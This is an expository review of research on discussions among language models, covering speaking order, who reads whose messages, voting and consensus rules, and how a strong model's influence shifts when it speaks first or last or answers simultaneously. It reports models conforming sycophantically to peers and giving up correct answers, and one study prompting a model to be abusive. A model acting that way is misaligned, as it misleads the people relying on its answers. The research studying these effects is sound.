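# Turn-Taking and Equal-Contribution Rules in Discussions Among Language Models, and the Dominance of the Strongest Model

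## How a discussion among language models is run

A language model is a program that continues text. In a discussion among language models, two or more of them answer the same question, read one another's answers, and may revise their own before the group returns a single answer. The hope is that the models will catch each other's mistakes. Most researchers call the method "multi-agent debate", where an agent is one model with its own instructions and record of the exchange. "Discussion" is the broader term, since in many set-ups the models are not assigned opposing positions to argue.

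Discussion among language models is a new method. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 141 studies, including 14 from 2023 and 70 from 2025, although the search ended in July 2025. Those studies contained 151 distinct set-ups. In 81.5 percent of the set-ups, every participant ran on the same underlying model, and 27.8 percent put different models into one discussion (some did both). Most of this work therefore offers no evidence on what happens when one participant is more capable than the rest. The strong model in a group is the one that answers most accurately on its own, so a model can be strong in one group and weak in another.

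### Who writes next, and who reads what

A language model writes by prediction. It takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), assigns a probability to every possible next token, adds one, and repeats. Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exchange-of-Thought*, write the probability of a whole text as a product,

$$p(s)=\prod_i p(s_i \mid s_1,\dots,s_{i-1}),$$

in which each token depends only on the tokens before it. A model at work on a message therefore cannot overhear another model or break off to answer it. Another participant's message has an effect only if an ordinary program pastes it into the text that the model receives before it starts to write. Whoever sets up the discussion must decide whose turn it is to write and which earlier messages that participant gets to read. Becker (2024), in *Multi-Agent Large Language Models for Conversational Task-Solving*, calls these two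 choices turn order and visibility.

Manning, Zhu and Horton (2024), in *Automated Social Science*, had to decide who would speak next when copies of GPT-4 acted out a bail hearing and an auction. Three speakers can take turns in six orders and four speakers in 24, and people in conversation rarely keep to any of them. The researchers wrote six rules. Participants may speak in a fixed or random order, or a central figure such as an auctioneer may alternate with the others, again in a fixed or random order. The last two rules use a coordinator, a separate model that reads the transcript. It either chooses the next speaker or has every participant draft a reply in private, then adds one draft to the transcript and deletes the rest. The models have no built-in way to end the conversation, so the coordinator also decided after each statement whether to continue, up to a limit of twenty statements.

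Experiments on group answers mostly use simpler rules. In a round-robin, participants write one after another in a fixed order, and each reads everything said so far. In simultaneous answering, all of them write at once and see the others' messages only in the next round. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives an exact version of the simultaneous rule. Leaving aside the special instructions of that study, participant $i$ first answers the question $x$ alone, and in every later round $t$ it writes

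$$z_i^{(t)}=\mathrm{LLM}_i\big(x,\;H_i^{(t-1)},\;Z_{-i}^{(t-1)}\big),$$

where $H_i^{(t-1)}$ is its own history and $Z_{-i}^{(t-1)}$ stands for the other participants' messages from the round before. The experiment ran for three rounds, one answer and two revisions.

A round-robin differs from this only in that participant $i$ also reads what the earlier speakers have written in the current round. In the first round, the third speaker reads two answers before writing its own, while the first speaker reads none. *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates* (2025) states that simultaneous answering is meant to remove this asymmetry, and describes a variant in which an extra model summarises each round for all participants.

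Motger and colleagues found that models spoke in turn in 42.4 percent of set-ups, answered simultaneously in 47.0 percent, and did some of each in 8.0 percent. They noted that researchers who use a speaking order seldom treat it as a variable, even though an early message may anchor all the later ones. Mixed set-ups usually begin with independent answers. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026), for example, every member first commits to a choice and writes a paragraph of reasons, then a router passes one member's contribution to another for a reply.

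Discussions also differ in which messages each model can read. Yin and colleagues described four patterns, which later researchers have adopted under the same names. In "memory", all models write to a shared log that everyone reads. In "report", one central model reads all the others, and they read only the central model. In "relay", the models form a circle and each reads its predecessor. In "debate", as Yin and colleagues use the word, two models exchange messages while a third collects what they write and sends nothing back. The table gives the number of messages that three participants read per round according to Yin and colleagues' formulas, which also count a model's own previous message. It also gives the average number of messages that Becker's participants wrote before they agreed.

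| Pattern | Who reads whom | Messages read per round (Yin and colleagues) | Messages written before agreement (Becker) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | everyone reads everyone | 9 | 4.79 |
| Report | the centre reads all, the others read the centre | 7 | 5.23 |
| Relay | each reads its predecessor | 6 | 7.00 |
| Debate | two read each other, a third collects | 7 | 7.58 |

The two columns come from different versions of the patterns, so the same name can refer to different timing. Yin and colleagues had each model write from the previous round's messages, so the models answered simultaneously even in the open logbook. Becker kept the names but had the participants speak in turn, and in "debate" the pair wrote twice per round.

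Becker's participants were three copies of Llama 3 70B, each with the persona of a different expert, and they worked on six kinds of task, from translation to ethical questions. Memory and relay had the same turn order and differed only in who could read what, so the gap between 4.79 and 7.00 messages is a fair measure of how much restricted reading slows a discussion. Task scores were similar. Under memory, relay and report, discussions often ended after three messages, one from each participant, with the other two accepting the first speaker's draft unchanged. Becker could not tell whether the models were good at compromising or reluctant to propose anything new once they had a passable draft.

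In the report pattern, the central participant is often a moderator, which runs the exchange or sums it up. Motger and colleagues found a moderator in 17.2 percent of set-ups. Some moderators only keep the order, while others steer the subject or filter which contributions go forward. A moderator that filters contributions can affect the result without a vote.

### How the group settles on an answer

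Participants may still disagree when the discussion ends. The most common way to settle on an answer is a majority vote, which Motger and colleagues found in 46.4 percent of the 97 set-ups that had a formal rule for doing so. Another 20.6 percent required consensus, meaning that the participants continue until they agree on one answer. Most of the rest used scores, weighted votes, averages or a judge's assessment of the arguments. Across all 151 set-ups, a judge made the final decision in 39.1 percent.

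In practice, a consensus rule needs a fallback in case the models don't agree. Becker required all three participants to agree during the first five rounds and only a majority after that. After seven rounds, the latest draft became the answer even without a majority. Yin and colleagues ended the discussion as soon as a majority agreed, and let a model leave once it had given the same answer twice in a row.

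These rules distribute power differently. In a majority vote among three models, a strong model loses to two weak ones that agree unless it persuades at least one of them to switch. If the decision must be unanimous, a single model that never changes its answer can hold out until the others give in, whether it is right or wrong. A judge can choose an answer that few models support, so the outcome depends on how well the judge can tell a good argument from a bad one.

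Kaesberg (2024), in *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations*, compared the three methods and found that consensus did better on knowledge tasks, while voting and judges did better on logic tasks. But all the participants in a group ran on the same model, so the comparison doesn't show which method best keeps a strong model from dominating.

### Contribution share and influence

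Suppose that models A, B and C discuss a hundred questions, and that the three start with different answers to each one. On every question, each model writes one message, and then they vote. A's messages are 900 words long, and B's and C's are 300 words each. The models take equal turns, but their text shares are 60, 20 and 20 percent. The organiser then imposes a message cap, which limits each message to 300 words. All three models now write 300 words per question, so each has a third of the text.

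Both sets of figures are contribution shares, which measure how much of the talking each participant did. They don't measure whose answer prevails, which requires comparing the group's final answers with the participants' initial ones. Suppose the group adopts A's first answer on 70 of 100 questions, B's on 20 and C's on 10. A's influence is then 70 percent. This could happen before the cap, after it, or both times. A could also write its 900 words and prevail on only 15 questions, because B and C keep siding with each other. If A writes a third of the text and its answer prevails on 70 percent of the questions, the equal-contribution rule has equalized contributions but A still dominates, in the sense that its influence far exceeds its share of the group.

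The count leaves out questions on which all the models agreed from the start, because a win for A there is also a win for B and C. Studies of mixed teams turn the same idea into a formal measure. The count does not show how A won. A's messages may have contained the better arguments, or A may have kept its answer while B and C gave up theirs. In the second case, A won because of their susceptibility, which is how readily a model abandons its own answer after reading a peer's. If B and C yield to any contrary message, a participant that never yields will beat them every time, even when it is wrong. Dominance is not necessarily a fault, however. If A was right on 65 of the 70 questions it won, the group may have done well to follow it.

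Becker found that when models summarised news articles, longer messages drew slightly more agreement from the other participants. The rank correlation was 0.17, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, and in most other tasks it was close to zero. Becker takes the result for summaries as a sign that long messages can monopolise a discussion. That seems a strong conclusion to draw from so small a correlation, especially since a longer summary has more room for what each participant wanted included.

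The arrangement of a discussion can affect how much each participant writes. In translation under the report pattern, the central participant's messages were about 26 tokens longer than those of the other two, and the average message was 129 tokens long. Becker did not find this difference in question answering.

### Equal turns in human groups

The best-known support for the idea that groups do better when their members speak about equally often comes from psychology. Woolley and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, tested 699 people in groups of two to five. According to Harvard Kennedy School's summary of the study, there were 192 groups, and the tasks were visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral decisions and bargaining over resources. Groups that did well on one kind of task tended to do well on the others. This general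 ability did not correlate strongly with the members' average intelligence or with that of the most intelligent member. It did correlate with the members' social sensitivity, the proportion of women, and how evenly the group shared speaking turns.

Bates and Gupta (2017) disputed the finding in *Smart Groups of Smart People*. In three studies with 312 people, they found no support for the effect of turn-taking, and they attributed about 80 percent of the differences between groups to the intelligence of their members.

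The 2010 result, even if it holds, is a correlation. Equal turns may help a group think, or they may result from something else, such as members listening to each other. In a round-robin among language models, the organiser imposes equal turns, so any benefit has to come from the turns themselves. The psychologists also measured turns, whereas a cap on message length equalises words. The idea of an equal-contribution rule comes from research on people, but that research is not evidence that the rule helps models, so it has to be tested on them separately.

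Such experiments first have to establish whether a different speaking order, simultaneous answers or a limit on length changes whose answer the group adopts, and whether that answer improves. If a strong model prevails despite equal turns, they also have to establish why, since prevailing through better arguments calls for a different remedy than prevailing by simply not changing its answer. If speaking rules are not enough, the remaining questions are what changes when a judge decides, and whether it matters that the judge is outside the discussion or represents more than one side.

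## Speaking order with one strong and two weak models

In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) put one strong model into a round-robin with two copies of a weaker model and changed only the strong model's place in the speaking order. Every participant wrote one message per round for four rounds, so the strong model had a third of the turns whether it spoke first or last. Even so, its influence was 21 percentage points higher when it spoke first.

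### The groups and the questions

The researchers formed ten combinations from seven models. The strong model was either Gemini 2.5 Flash or Gemini 3 Flash. The weak model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 Scout, Mistral Small or Ministral 14B. Working alone, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 52.6 percent of the questions correctly and Gemini 3 Flash 72.0 percent. The weak models scored between 36 and 44 percent.

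The questions came from four multiple-choice benchmarks. MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects, GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions, SuperGPQA spans 285 graduate disciplines, and AQuA-RAT contains algebra word problems. Xu and colleagues used all of GPQA Diamond and 200 randomly chosen questions from each of the others.

The strong model spoke either first or last, so in the first round it had read either nothing or both weak copies' messages. The weak copies spoke one after the other in both orders. After twelve messages, the group's answer was the majority answer from the last round. The researchers counted the 0.1 percent of discussions without a majority as wrong.

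### How the influence measure works

Xu and colleagues had every model answer every question alone so that they could tell whose answer prevailed in the discussion. The strong model's solo answer is $a_S$, the weak model's is $a_W$, and the group's final answer is $a_F$. One solo answer represents both weak participants because they are copies of the same model.

The researchers then discarded the questions on which $a_S$ and $a_W$ were the same. They also discarded those on which the group ended on a third answer that neither side had given alone, since neither side could take the credit. About 45 percent of the questions remained. The strong model's influence is the share of those on which the group adopted its solo answer:

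$$I_S=\frac{\text{number of questions with } a_S\neq a_W \text{ and } a_F=a_S}{\text{number of questions with } a_S\neq a_W \text{ and } a_F\in\{a_S,a_W\}}$$

The weak side's influence is 100 percent minus the strong side's. Neither figure depends on whether the winning answer was correct.

An influence of 50 percent is more than an equal share for the strong model, which is one of three participants. If the three had voted without discussion, the two weak copies would nearly always have given the same answer and outvoted the strong model, leaving its influence close to zero. Any influence above that comes from the discussion.

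Using solo answers also catches disagreements that never appear in the transcript. One SuperGPQA question asks how engineers choose the dimensions of a key, the small piece of metal that locks a gear or pulley to a shaft. Answering alone, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly chose the diameter of the shaft, while Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite chose the thickness of the key. When two copies of Flash Lite spoke first, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with them in its opening message and never mentioned its solo answer. All three kept the wrong answer to the end. Someone reading only the transcript would not count this as a disagreement, but Xu and colleagues' measure counts it as one that the weak side won.

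### The effect of speaking first

The table gives the averages over the ten model combinations, in percent.

| Benchmark | Strong model's influence, speaking last | Strong model's influence, speaking first | Group accuracy, strong model last | Group accuracy, strong model first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 63.2 | 82.2 | 73.9 | 75.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 53.6 | 74.8 | 58.6 | 60.7 |
| SuperGPQA | 45.2 | 81.1 | 49.3 | 54.0 |
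| AQuA-RAT | 73.3 | 81.4 | 84.0 | 85.5 |
| All four | 58.8 | 79.8 | 66.4 | 68.8 |

In all 40 comparisons (ten combinations on four benchmarks), the strong model had more influence when it spoke first. On SuperGPQA, it lost more than half of the disagreements when it spoke last. The effect on accuracy was less consistent. Putting the strong model first raised accuracy in 30 comparisons, lowered it in eight and made no difference in two.

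Accuracy rose by only 2.3 points, while influence rose by 21. The influence figures cover about 45 percent of the questions, so a 21-point shift means the winning side changed on roughly nine questions in every hundred. Those nine changes produced a net gain of only about two correct answers. On some of the nine, both sides were probably wrong, which happens easily with up to ten options, and on others the weak model was right.

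Both orders did better on average than the strong model alone, which scored 62.3 percent, but most of the gain came from groups with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the strong model. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 52.6 percent alone, while its groups scored 61.6 percent when it spoke last and 63.5 percent when it spoke first. Gemini 3 Flash scored 72.0 percent alone, and its groups scored 74.1 percent when it spoke first but 71.2 percent, slightly below its solo score, when it spoke last.

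Xu and colleagues suggest that the weak models contributed useful information, since the group did better than its best member did alone. They may be right, but that model gave one brief reply when working alone and had four turns in the discussion, so some of the improvement could come from the chance to reconsider the question.

Xu and colleagues call their result a first-speaker bias, but majority pressure could explain part of the 21 points. A strong model that speaks last has to contradict two participants that already agree, while one that speaks first has nobody to contradict. Having the strong model speak second would help separate the two explanations, but the researchers tested only the first and last positions.

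### A larger capability gap

The order mattered less when the strong model was much better than the weak one. Xu and colleagues took the capability gap for each pair on each benchmark and estimated its effect with a regression:

$$Y=\beta_0+\beta_1F+\beta_2G+\beta_3FG+u_{\text{pair}}+u_{\text{benchmark}}+\varepsilon$$

Here $Y$ is the strong model's influence, and $F$ is 1 if that model speaks first and 0 if it speaks last. $G$ is the capability gap minus its average of about 21 points, so a gap of 31 points gives $G=10$. The $u$ terms let each pair and each benchmark have its own baseline level of influence, and $\varepsilon$ is the unexplained remainder.

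The estimates were 21.0 for $\beta_1$, 0.90 for $\beta_2$ and −0.385 for $\beta_3$. Each extra point of capability gap adds 0.90 points of influence to a strong model that speaks last, but only about 0.52 to one that speaks first. The advantage of speaking first is $21.0-0.385G$, which is about 25 points for a gap of 11 and about 13 for a gap of 41.

In two of the pairs, speaking order mattered less when the accuracy gap was larger. Gemini 2.5 Flash was only 8 points more accurate than Flash Lite, and its influence across the four benchmarks averaged 36 percent when it spoke last and 73 percent when it spoke first. Gemini 3 Flash was 36 points more accurate than GPT-4o mini, and its influence averaged 80 percent when it spoke last and 92 percent when it spoke first. Part of the difference may be arithmetic, since a model that already wins 80 percent of disagreements when it speaks last can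 gain at most 20 points by speaking first.

The effect of the gap's size is also hard to separate from the choice of strong model. Only two models filled that role, and most of the larger gaps occurred with Gemini 3 Flash. If Gemini 3 Flash is less prone to changing its answer than Gemini 2.5 Flash, some of the effect would come from that trait rather than from the size of the gap.

Speaking order had less effect on the strong model's influence when the gap between the strong and weak models was large. Group accuracy was 2.3 points higher when the strong model spoke first, and this difference did not change significantly with the size of the gap.

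### Prompts for agreeableness and extraversion

Xu and colleagues next asked whether a strong model that speaks last could regain its influence if it behaved differently. They used prompts to vary two of the Big Five personality traits, agreeableness and extraversion. For low agreeableness, they told the model to challenge flaws in the others' reasoning and to keep its answer unless it met strong counter-evidence. For high agreeableness, they told it to accommodate the others and lean towards compromise. For extraversion, they told it to be either confident and assertive or reserved and cautious.

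In the table, the changes are in percentage points, compared with the same order without any personality prompt. The strong model spoke last throughout.

| Prompt | Change in strong model's influence | Change in group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model less agreeable | +9.6 | +1.6 |
| Strong model more agreeable | −11.1 | −5.1 |
| Weak models less agreeable | −4.8 | −2.4 |
| Weak models more agreeable | +3.8 | 0.0 |
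| Strong model less agreeable, weak models more agreeable | +12.6 | +0.8 |
| Strong model more extraverted | −3.0 | −2.2 |
| Strong model less extraverted | −4.1 | −2.5 |
| Weak models more extraverted | +3.9 | +0.1 |
| Weak models less extraverted | +3.9 | +0.8 |

The less agreeable side gained influence. In the discussion about the key and the shaft, the low-agreeableness prompt led Gemini 2.5 Flash to keep its own answer and criticise the weak copies' answer. Both copies switched to the right answer in the next round. The prompts hardly changed how well the models did alone, so the gain in accuracy probably came from the discussion.

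The combination in the fifth row gave the strong model the most influence of any prompt (71.4 percent), but accuracy was 67.2 percent, compared with 68.1 percent when only the strong model had a prompt. Xu and colleagues conclude that the strong model needs enough resistance to overcome its late position, but not so much influence that the weak models' contributions are lost. However, the difference is under one point, and they report no significance test. Their results on speaking order are also evidence against a general limit on useful influence. When the strong model spoke first, with no prompt, it had 79.8 percent of the influence, and those groups were the most accurate on average. A more likely explanation for the lower accuracy is that weak models told to accommodate also give up correct answers. Whether a group should want its strongest member to have more influence depends on how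 often that member is wrong.

Much of the effect of agreeableness seems to come from the explicit instruction to resist or compromise. Xu and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o mini and Gemini 3 Flash, using a shorter prompt that only named the trait. The less agreeable side again had more influence, but the difference between a strong model with low and with high agreeableness was only 4 points, compared with 18 points on MMLU-Pro and 21 on GPQA Diamond for the same pair with the longer prompts.

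In the extraversion results, whichever side received a prompt lost three or four points of influence, whether the prompt made it more or less extraverted. The prompt itself may be responsible, because it listed all five traits and set the other four to "neutral", while the comparison group received no list. A comparison group with every trait set to "neutral" would show whether the list alone reduces a model's influence.

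High-extraversion prompts generally produced longer messages than low-extraversion prompts, but didn't consistently increase influence. Agreeableness affected influence without consistently changing message length. In these discussions, a participant's influence depended more on how readily it conceded than on how much it wrote.

### When the later text carries more weight

*Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates* reports that views placed later have more influence on the outcome, which appears to be the opposite result. In that experiment, copies of one model first solved a problem independently. Each copy then read the others' finished solutions, listed one after another in a single text, and revised its answer. The researchers varied the order of the solutions.

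The "Truth Last" arrangement puts the correct solutions at the end. This raised accuracy on logic puzzles from 70.4 to 81.8 percent with ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, and from 87.2 to 90.4 percent with GPT-4o mini. The arrangement shows how much position can matter, but nobody could use it in practice because the organiser would have to know the right answer beforehand.

A more extreme test gave Qwen2.5-7B 80 finished solutions to one puzzle about the ages of seven vehicles, 40 correct and 40 wrong. The model answered correctly in none of its attempts when the wrong solutions came last, in 56 percent when the two kinds alternated, and in 94 percent when the correct ones came last. On two other puzzles, moving the correct solutions from the front to the back raised accuracy from 4 to 100 percent and from 2 to 78 percent. Three puzzles are a small sample, and few real discussions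 group their messages this way. Still, with equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions, changing only their order was enough to reverse the model's answer.

Both results can be true, because the two experiments changed different things. In *Key Decision-Makers*, every solution was already written, so moving one to the front or back of the text left its wording unchanged. In Xu and colleagues' round-robin, the order determined what the participants wrote. Gemini 2.5 Flash's correct answer about the shaft was missing from the text because the model had read two messages in favour of another answer before writing its own.

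The two effects can reinforce each other. Suppose the first speaker answers B and the next two adopt it. The latest message then also contains B, so a participant that gives most weight to recent text favours the first speaker's answer. Xu and colleagues draw the same distinction between arranging existing views and changing the course of the exchange. Neither experiment tested both effects together, and the two differed in the number of participants and the models used.

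*Key Decision-Makers* also describes a version that does not require knowing the right answer. After each round, it puts the answer that most participants share at the end of the text. The gains from this method were smaller. On the logic puzzles, accuracy rose from 41.2 to 50.0 percent for Qwen2.5-3B, an even smaller model, and from 87.2 to 89.2 percent for GPT-4o mini. Each group consisted of copies of one model, for which agreement is a reasonable sign of a correct answer. In a group with one strong model and two copies of a weak one, the weak copies would usually share an answer, and the method would put that answer in the favoured final position.

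### Other evidence for an advantage in going first

In Xu and colleagues' experiment, a strong model that spoke last also faced a majority. *Beyond Inefficiency* (Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold, 2026) simulated debates between two participants, so no majority could form. The researchers mainly studied the harm rudeness does, so in many debates they told one side to be abusive. The two sides argued for and against propositions such as "We should ban gambling", each trying to convince the other, and the researchers recorded who won.

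The side that argued first won more often with all three models. With Llama 3.1 405B, it won 69 percent of the time when it argued for the proposition and 68 percent when it argued against. With GPT-OSS 120B, it won 66 percent of the time on either side. The advantage was smallest with Mistral 24B, where the first side won 58 percent of the time when it argued for and 62 percent when it argued against.

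Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold offer two explanations. Models may be anchoring, which means judging everything by the first piece of information received, or they may be sycophantic, agreeing with whoever is speaking, a habit they may acquire when developers train them on human approval. The experiment tests neither explanation, but it does suggest that going first helps even without a majority. The debates concerned contested opinions with no correct answer, so they cannot show whether this advantage makes a group less accurate. The abusive side won 60 to 75 percent of the time, which fits Xu and colleagues' finding that influence moves towards the less accommodating participant, although being abusive is not the same as refusing to compromise.

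Li, Patel and Du (2023) noticed a similar pattern in *PRD*, where two models discussed which of two answers to a question was better. Each model first wrote its own review. Both models could then read the two reviews, and they took turns for up to four messages. Li and colleagues compared how often a model changed its choice when it opened the discussion with how often it did so when it replied.

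When the reviewers disagreed at first, GPT-4 never changed its preference if it opened the discussion, and Claude changed its preference only twice. All the models changed their preferences more often when they replied, which Li and colleagues called the "discussion ordering effect". They also found that stronger models held on to their views more. Whether speaking first or second, GPT-4 kept its opinion against a dissenting partner in a total of 174 discussions, Claude in 94 and GPT-3.5 in 76. These are counts, not rates, so the comparison is rough.

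In Xu and colleagues' round-robin, a later speaker's view could change before it had written that view down. In Li and colleagues' older experiment, the models reviewed the answers independently and committed to a preference before the discussion began, but the one that replied was still more likely to change its preference. Collecting independent answers first records every view, but it may not remove the advantage of opening the discussion.

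### Random and rotating order

Drawing the speaking order at random for each question would prevent any participant from having the best place every time. Somebody still speaks first in each discussion, however, so a random order spreads the advantage across questions without removing it. Xu and colleagues' averages imply that if their strong model had spoken first on half of the questions and last on the other half, its influence would have been about 69 percent and the group's accuracy about 67.6 percent, both midway between the results for the fixed orders.

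Li and colleagues tested choosing the first speaker at random, using three pairs of different models. They measured accuracy on 140 questions by how often the pair's verdict matched the verdict human experts preferred.

| Pair | First-named model opens | Second-named model opens | Random opener |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and Claude | 74.3 | 72.9 | 72.9 |
| GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 | 71.4 | 75.0 | 73.1 |
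| GPT-3.5 and Claude | 70.0 | 67.1 | 68.6 |

The random opener did not beat the better fixed opener in any pair. In two pairs, its result was almost exactly halfway between those of the two fixed openers, as one would expect from averaging the two orders.

The table also gives some reason to doubt the advice to let the strongest model speak first. Both pairs that included GPT-3.5 did better when it opened, even though, working alone, GPT-4 and Claude each agreed with the experts more often than GPT-3.5 did. The differences between the two orders are only four or five questions out of 140, and the models date from 2023. Xu and colleagues have much more evidence, but it comes from multiple-choice questions, whereas the models here compared two long answers.

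*Key Decision-Makers* found that shuffling the positions at random gave about the same accuracy as keeping them fixed, over 20 repeated trials. The paper points out that a fixed order is one of the orders a random draw could produce. All the participants were copies of one model, so no strong participant was permanently in a good or bad position, and the result doesn't show how randomising would affect a group of strong and weak models.

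The organiser could rotate the speaking order by moving each participant one place along, either from question to question or from round to round within a single discussion. Rotating between questions would have the same effect as a random order, except that each participant would open exactly equally often. None of the studies here tested either version. Xu and colleagues' example of the key and the shaft suggests a weakness in rotating between rounds, which can help a model only if it still holds its own view after the first round. Gemini 2.5 Flash had already adopted the wrong answer by then and would probably have repeated it if it had opened the second round.

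## Taking turns or answering at the same time

Gemini 2.5 Flash gave up its correct answer about the shaft because it read two other messages before writing its own. Having the models answer simultaneously prevents this in the first round. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates*, gave the same models the same questions under both arrangements. GPT-4.1 almost never changed its answer when the models answered simultaneously, but readily adopted another model's answer when they took turns.

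### A thousand everyday disputes

The questions came from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit community where people describe a personal conflict and ask readers who was to blame. Sachdeva and van Nuenen collected 3,272 posts from the first three months of 2025 and kept the 1,000 that divided commenters most. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash chose among five verdicts: the poster was at fault, the other party was, both were, nobody was, or the post gave too little information.

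The models discussed the dilemmas in pairs under both arrangements, and as a group of three in round-robin. A discussion ended when everyone gave the same verdict, or after four rounds. The models had instructions to put the correct verdict first and not to switch merely to reach agreement. The dilemmas have no official answer, so the study can measure which models change their verdicts, but it can't show which are right or treat any of the three as the strong model.

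The table gives the results for simultaneous answering, in percent of all 1,000 dilemmas.

| Pair | Agreed in the first round | Changed its first verdict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and Claude | 66.1 | GPT-4.1 3.1, Claude 28.2 |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini | 53.6 | GPT-4.1 0.6, Gemini 41.2 |
| Claude and Gemini | 53.0 | Claude 34.1, Gemini 33.3 |

The change rates look low because they include dilemmas on which the pair agreed at once, which ended the discussion. GPT-4.1 and Claude disagreed at first on 339 dilemmas. Claude changed its verdict on 282 of those, and GPT-4.1 on 31. Of the 464 on which GPT-4.1 and Gemini disagreed, Gemini changed its verdict on 412 and GPT-4.1 on six.

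These counts also give a minimum for GPT-4.1's influence. GPT-4.1 and Gemini eventually agreed on 290 of their 464 disputes. Since GPT-4.1 changed its verdict on only six, at least 284 of the 290 ended on its first verdict, an influence of 98 percent. Against Claude, the same calculation gives at least 214 of 245, or 87 percent.

### The same models in round-robin

When Claude spoke first and GPT-4.1 second, nearly 90 percent of the discussions ended in the first round, whereas the two had agreed on only 66 percent when they answered simultaneously. If Claude's opening verdicts were about the same in both arrangements, GPT-4.1 must have adopted Claude's verdict on at least 24 of every 34 dilemmas (about 70 percent) on which they would otherwise have disagreed. By comparison, GPT-4.1 had yielded to Claude on fewer than 10 percent of their disputes.

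When GPT-4.1 spoke first and Claude second, only 40 percent of the discussions ended in the first round. Claude therefore agreed with GPT-4.1 less often after reading its verdict than without reading it. Perhaps a one-sided argument leads Claude to look for the other side, but the experiment doesn't test this. When Gemini spoke second, it matched either partner's verdict about 90 percent of the time.

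Sachdeva and van Nuenen report that GPT-4.1 changed its verdict more often in a round-robin than under simultaneous answering, though they show the round-robin change rates only in a chart, without exact figures. The change rate understates conformity in a round-robin because it doesn't count a second speaker that adopts the first speaker's view before giving its first verdict.

When all three models took part, nearly every dilemma ended in agreement. When Claude opened, about 90 percent ended in the first round, whichever model spoke next. When GPT-4.1 opened and Claude spoke third, the group blamed the other party, GPT-4.1's usual verdict, in more than 70 percent of the dilemmas. This effect disappeared when Claude spoke second. GPT-4.1 also changed its verdict more often when it spoke directly after Claude.

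Xu and colleagues found that speaking first was an advantage in all of their model combinations, but the advantage depends on which model speaks next. An opening message strongly affected GPT-4.1 and Gemini but had very little effect on Claude.

### One dilemma in both arrangements

Sachdeva and van Nuenen illustrate the two arrangements with a dispute about money and shared resources. Two models came to agree that nobody was at fault when they answered simultaneously, but went through all four rounds without agreeing when they took turns. This reverses the general pattern, in which taking turns produced more agreement. The researchers ran each experiment only once, with a setting that makes the models' answers vary from run to run, so the difference on this one dilemma may be due to chance.

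A second dispute shows how a verdict spreads through a round-robin. A man in Britain refused to take his girlfriend to Disneyland in Florida because he wanted to keep his savings for moving house, and she called the trip a dealbreaker. Gemini spoke first and blamed the girlfriend. Claude replied that nobody was at fault, since the two had different priorities. GPT-4.1 spoke third and began by agreeing with Claude. Gemini kept its verdict in the second round, blamed both people in the third, and accepted Claude's verdict in the fourth.

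If the three models had answered at the same time, GPT-4.1 would have written its verdict without reading Claude's. In discussions where the models did answer simultaneously, GPT-4.1 blamed the other party in 79 to 85 percent of its first verdicts. It might therefore have sided with Gemini against the girlfriend, leaving Claude outnumbered two to one.

### Why GPT-4.1 resists in one arrangement and conforms in the other

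Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted one statistical model to all the discussions to separate a model's tendency to repeat itself from its tendency to follow others. Each possible verdict $v$ gets a score, and a higher score makes the verdict more likely:

$$\theta_{mv}+\phi_{dv}+\alpha_m\,\mathbf{1}[v=v_{m,r-1}]+\gamma_{\text{prev},m}\,n_v^{\text{prev}}+\gamma_{\text{within},m}\,n_v^{\text{within}}$$

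The first term is model $m$'s general preference for the verdict, and the second is the effect of the dilemma $d$. The third, called inertia, applies only if the model gave the same verdict in the previous round. The last two terms count how often the verdict appeared in earlier rounds and how often earlier speakers have given it in the current round. When the models answer simultaneously, the last count is always zero.

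The table gives the estimates as odds ratios. A ratio of 5 means the odds of a verdict become five times as high, and a ratio of 1 means no effect.

| Model | Repeating its own last verdict | Each appearance in earlier rounds | Each appearance earlier in the same round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.27 | 1.29 | 8.68 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.49 | 1.47 | 1.05 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.83 | 1.01 | 5.21 |

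Suppose only Claude and GPT-4.1 discuss the Disneyland dispute, and GPT-4.1 on its own would have an 80 percent chance of blaming the girlfriend and a 20 percent chance of blaming nobody. These starting chances are invented, but the odds ratios are the estimates above. If Claude speaks first and blames nobody, GPT-4.1's odds of agreeing are multiplied by 8.68, rising from 0.25 to 2.17, which is a probability of about 68 percent.

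Under simultaneous answering, GPT-4.1 most likely begins by blaming the girlfriend. After it reads Claude's verdict, its odds of switching are one quarter, multiplied by 1.29 for Claude's verdict and divided by 8.27 for GPT-4.1's own, which gives a probability of about 4 percent. Claude usually gave way in such disputes, so both would probably end up blaming the girlfriend. The same two models, with the same initial leanings, would therefore probably reach opposite verdicts when taking turns and when answering simultaneously.

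GPT-4.1 resists changing its verdict once it has one. When it speaks second in the first round, it has no earlier verdict to offset the influence of the message it has just read. A direct test would have it write a private verdict before speaking second. In a similar setup by Li and colleagues, reviewers wrote their opinions before the exchange, and GPT-4 usually kept its own.

The size of these estimates depends on the formula. Adding terms for the combination of inertia and conformity improved the fit, although the differences between the three models mostly remained. With these terms included, an earlier speaker's verdict made Claude much more likely to repeat its own last verdict if the two matched, but had little effect if they conflicted. Claude was therefore responding to its peers, although the ratio of 1.05 might suggest otherwise.

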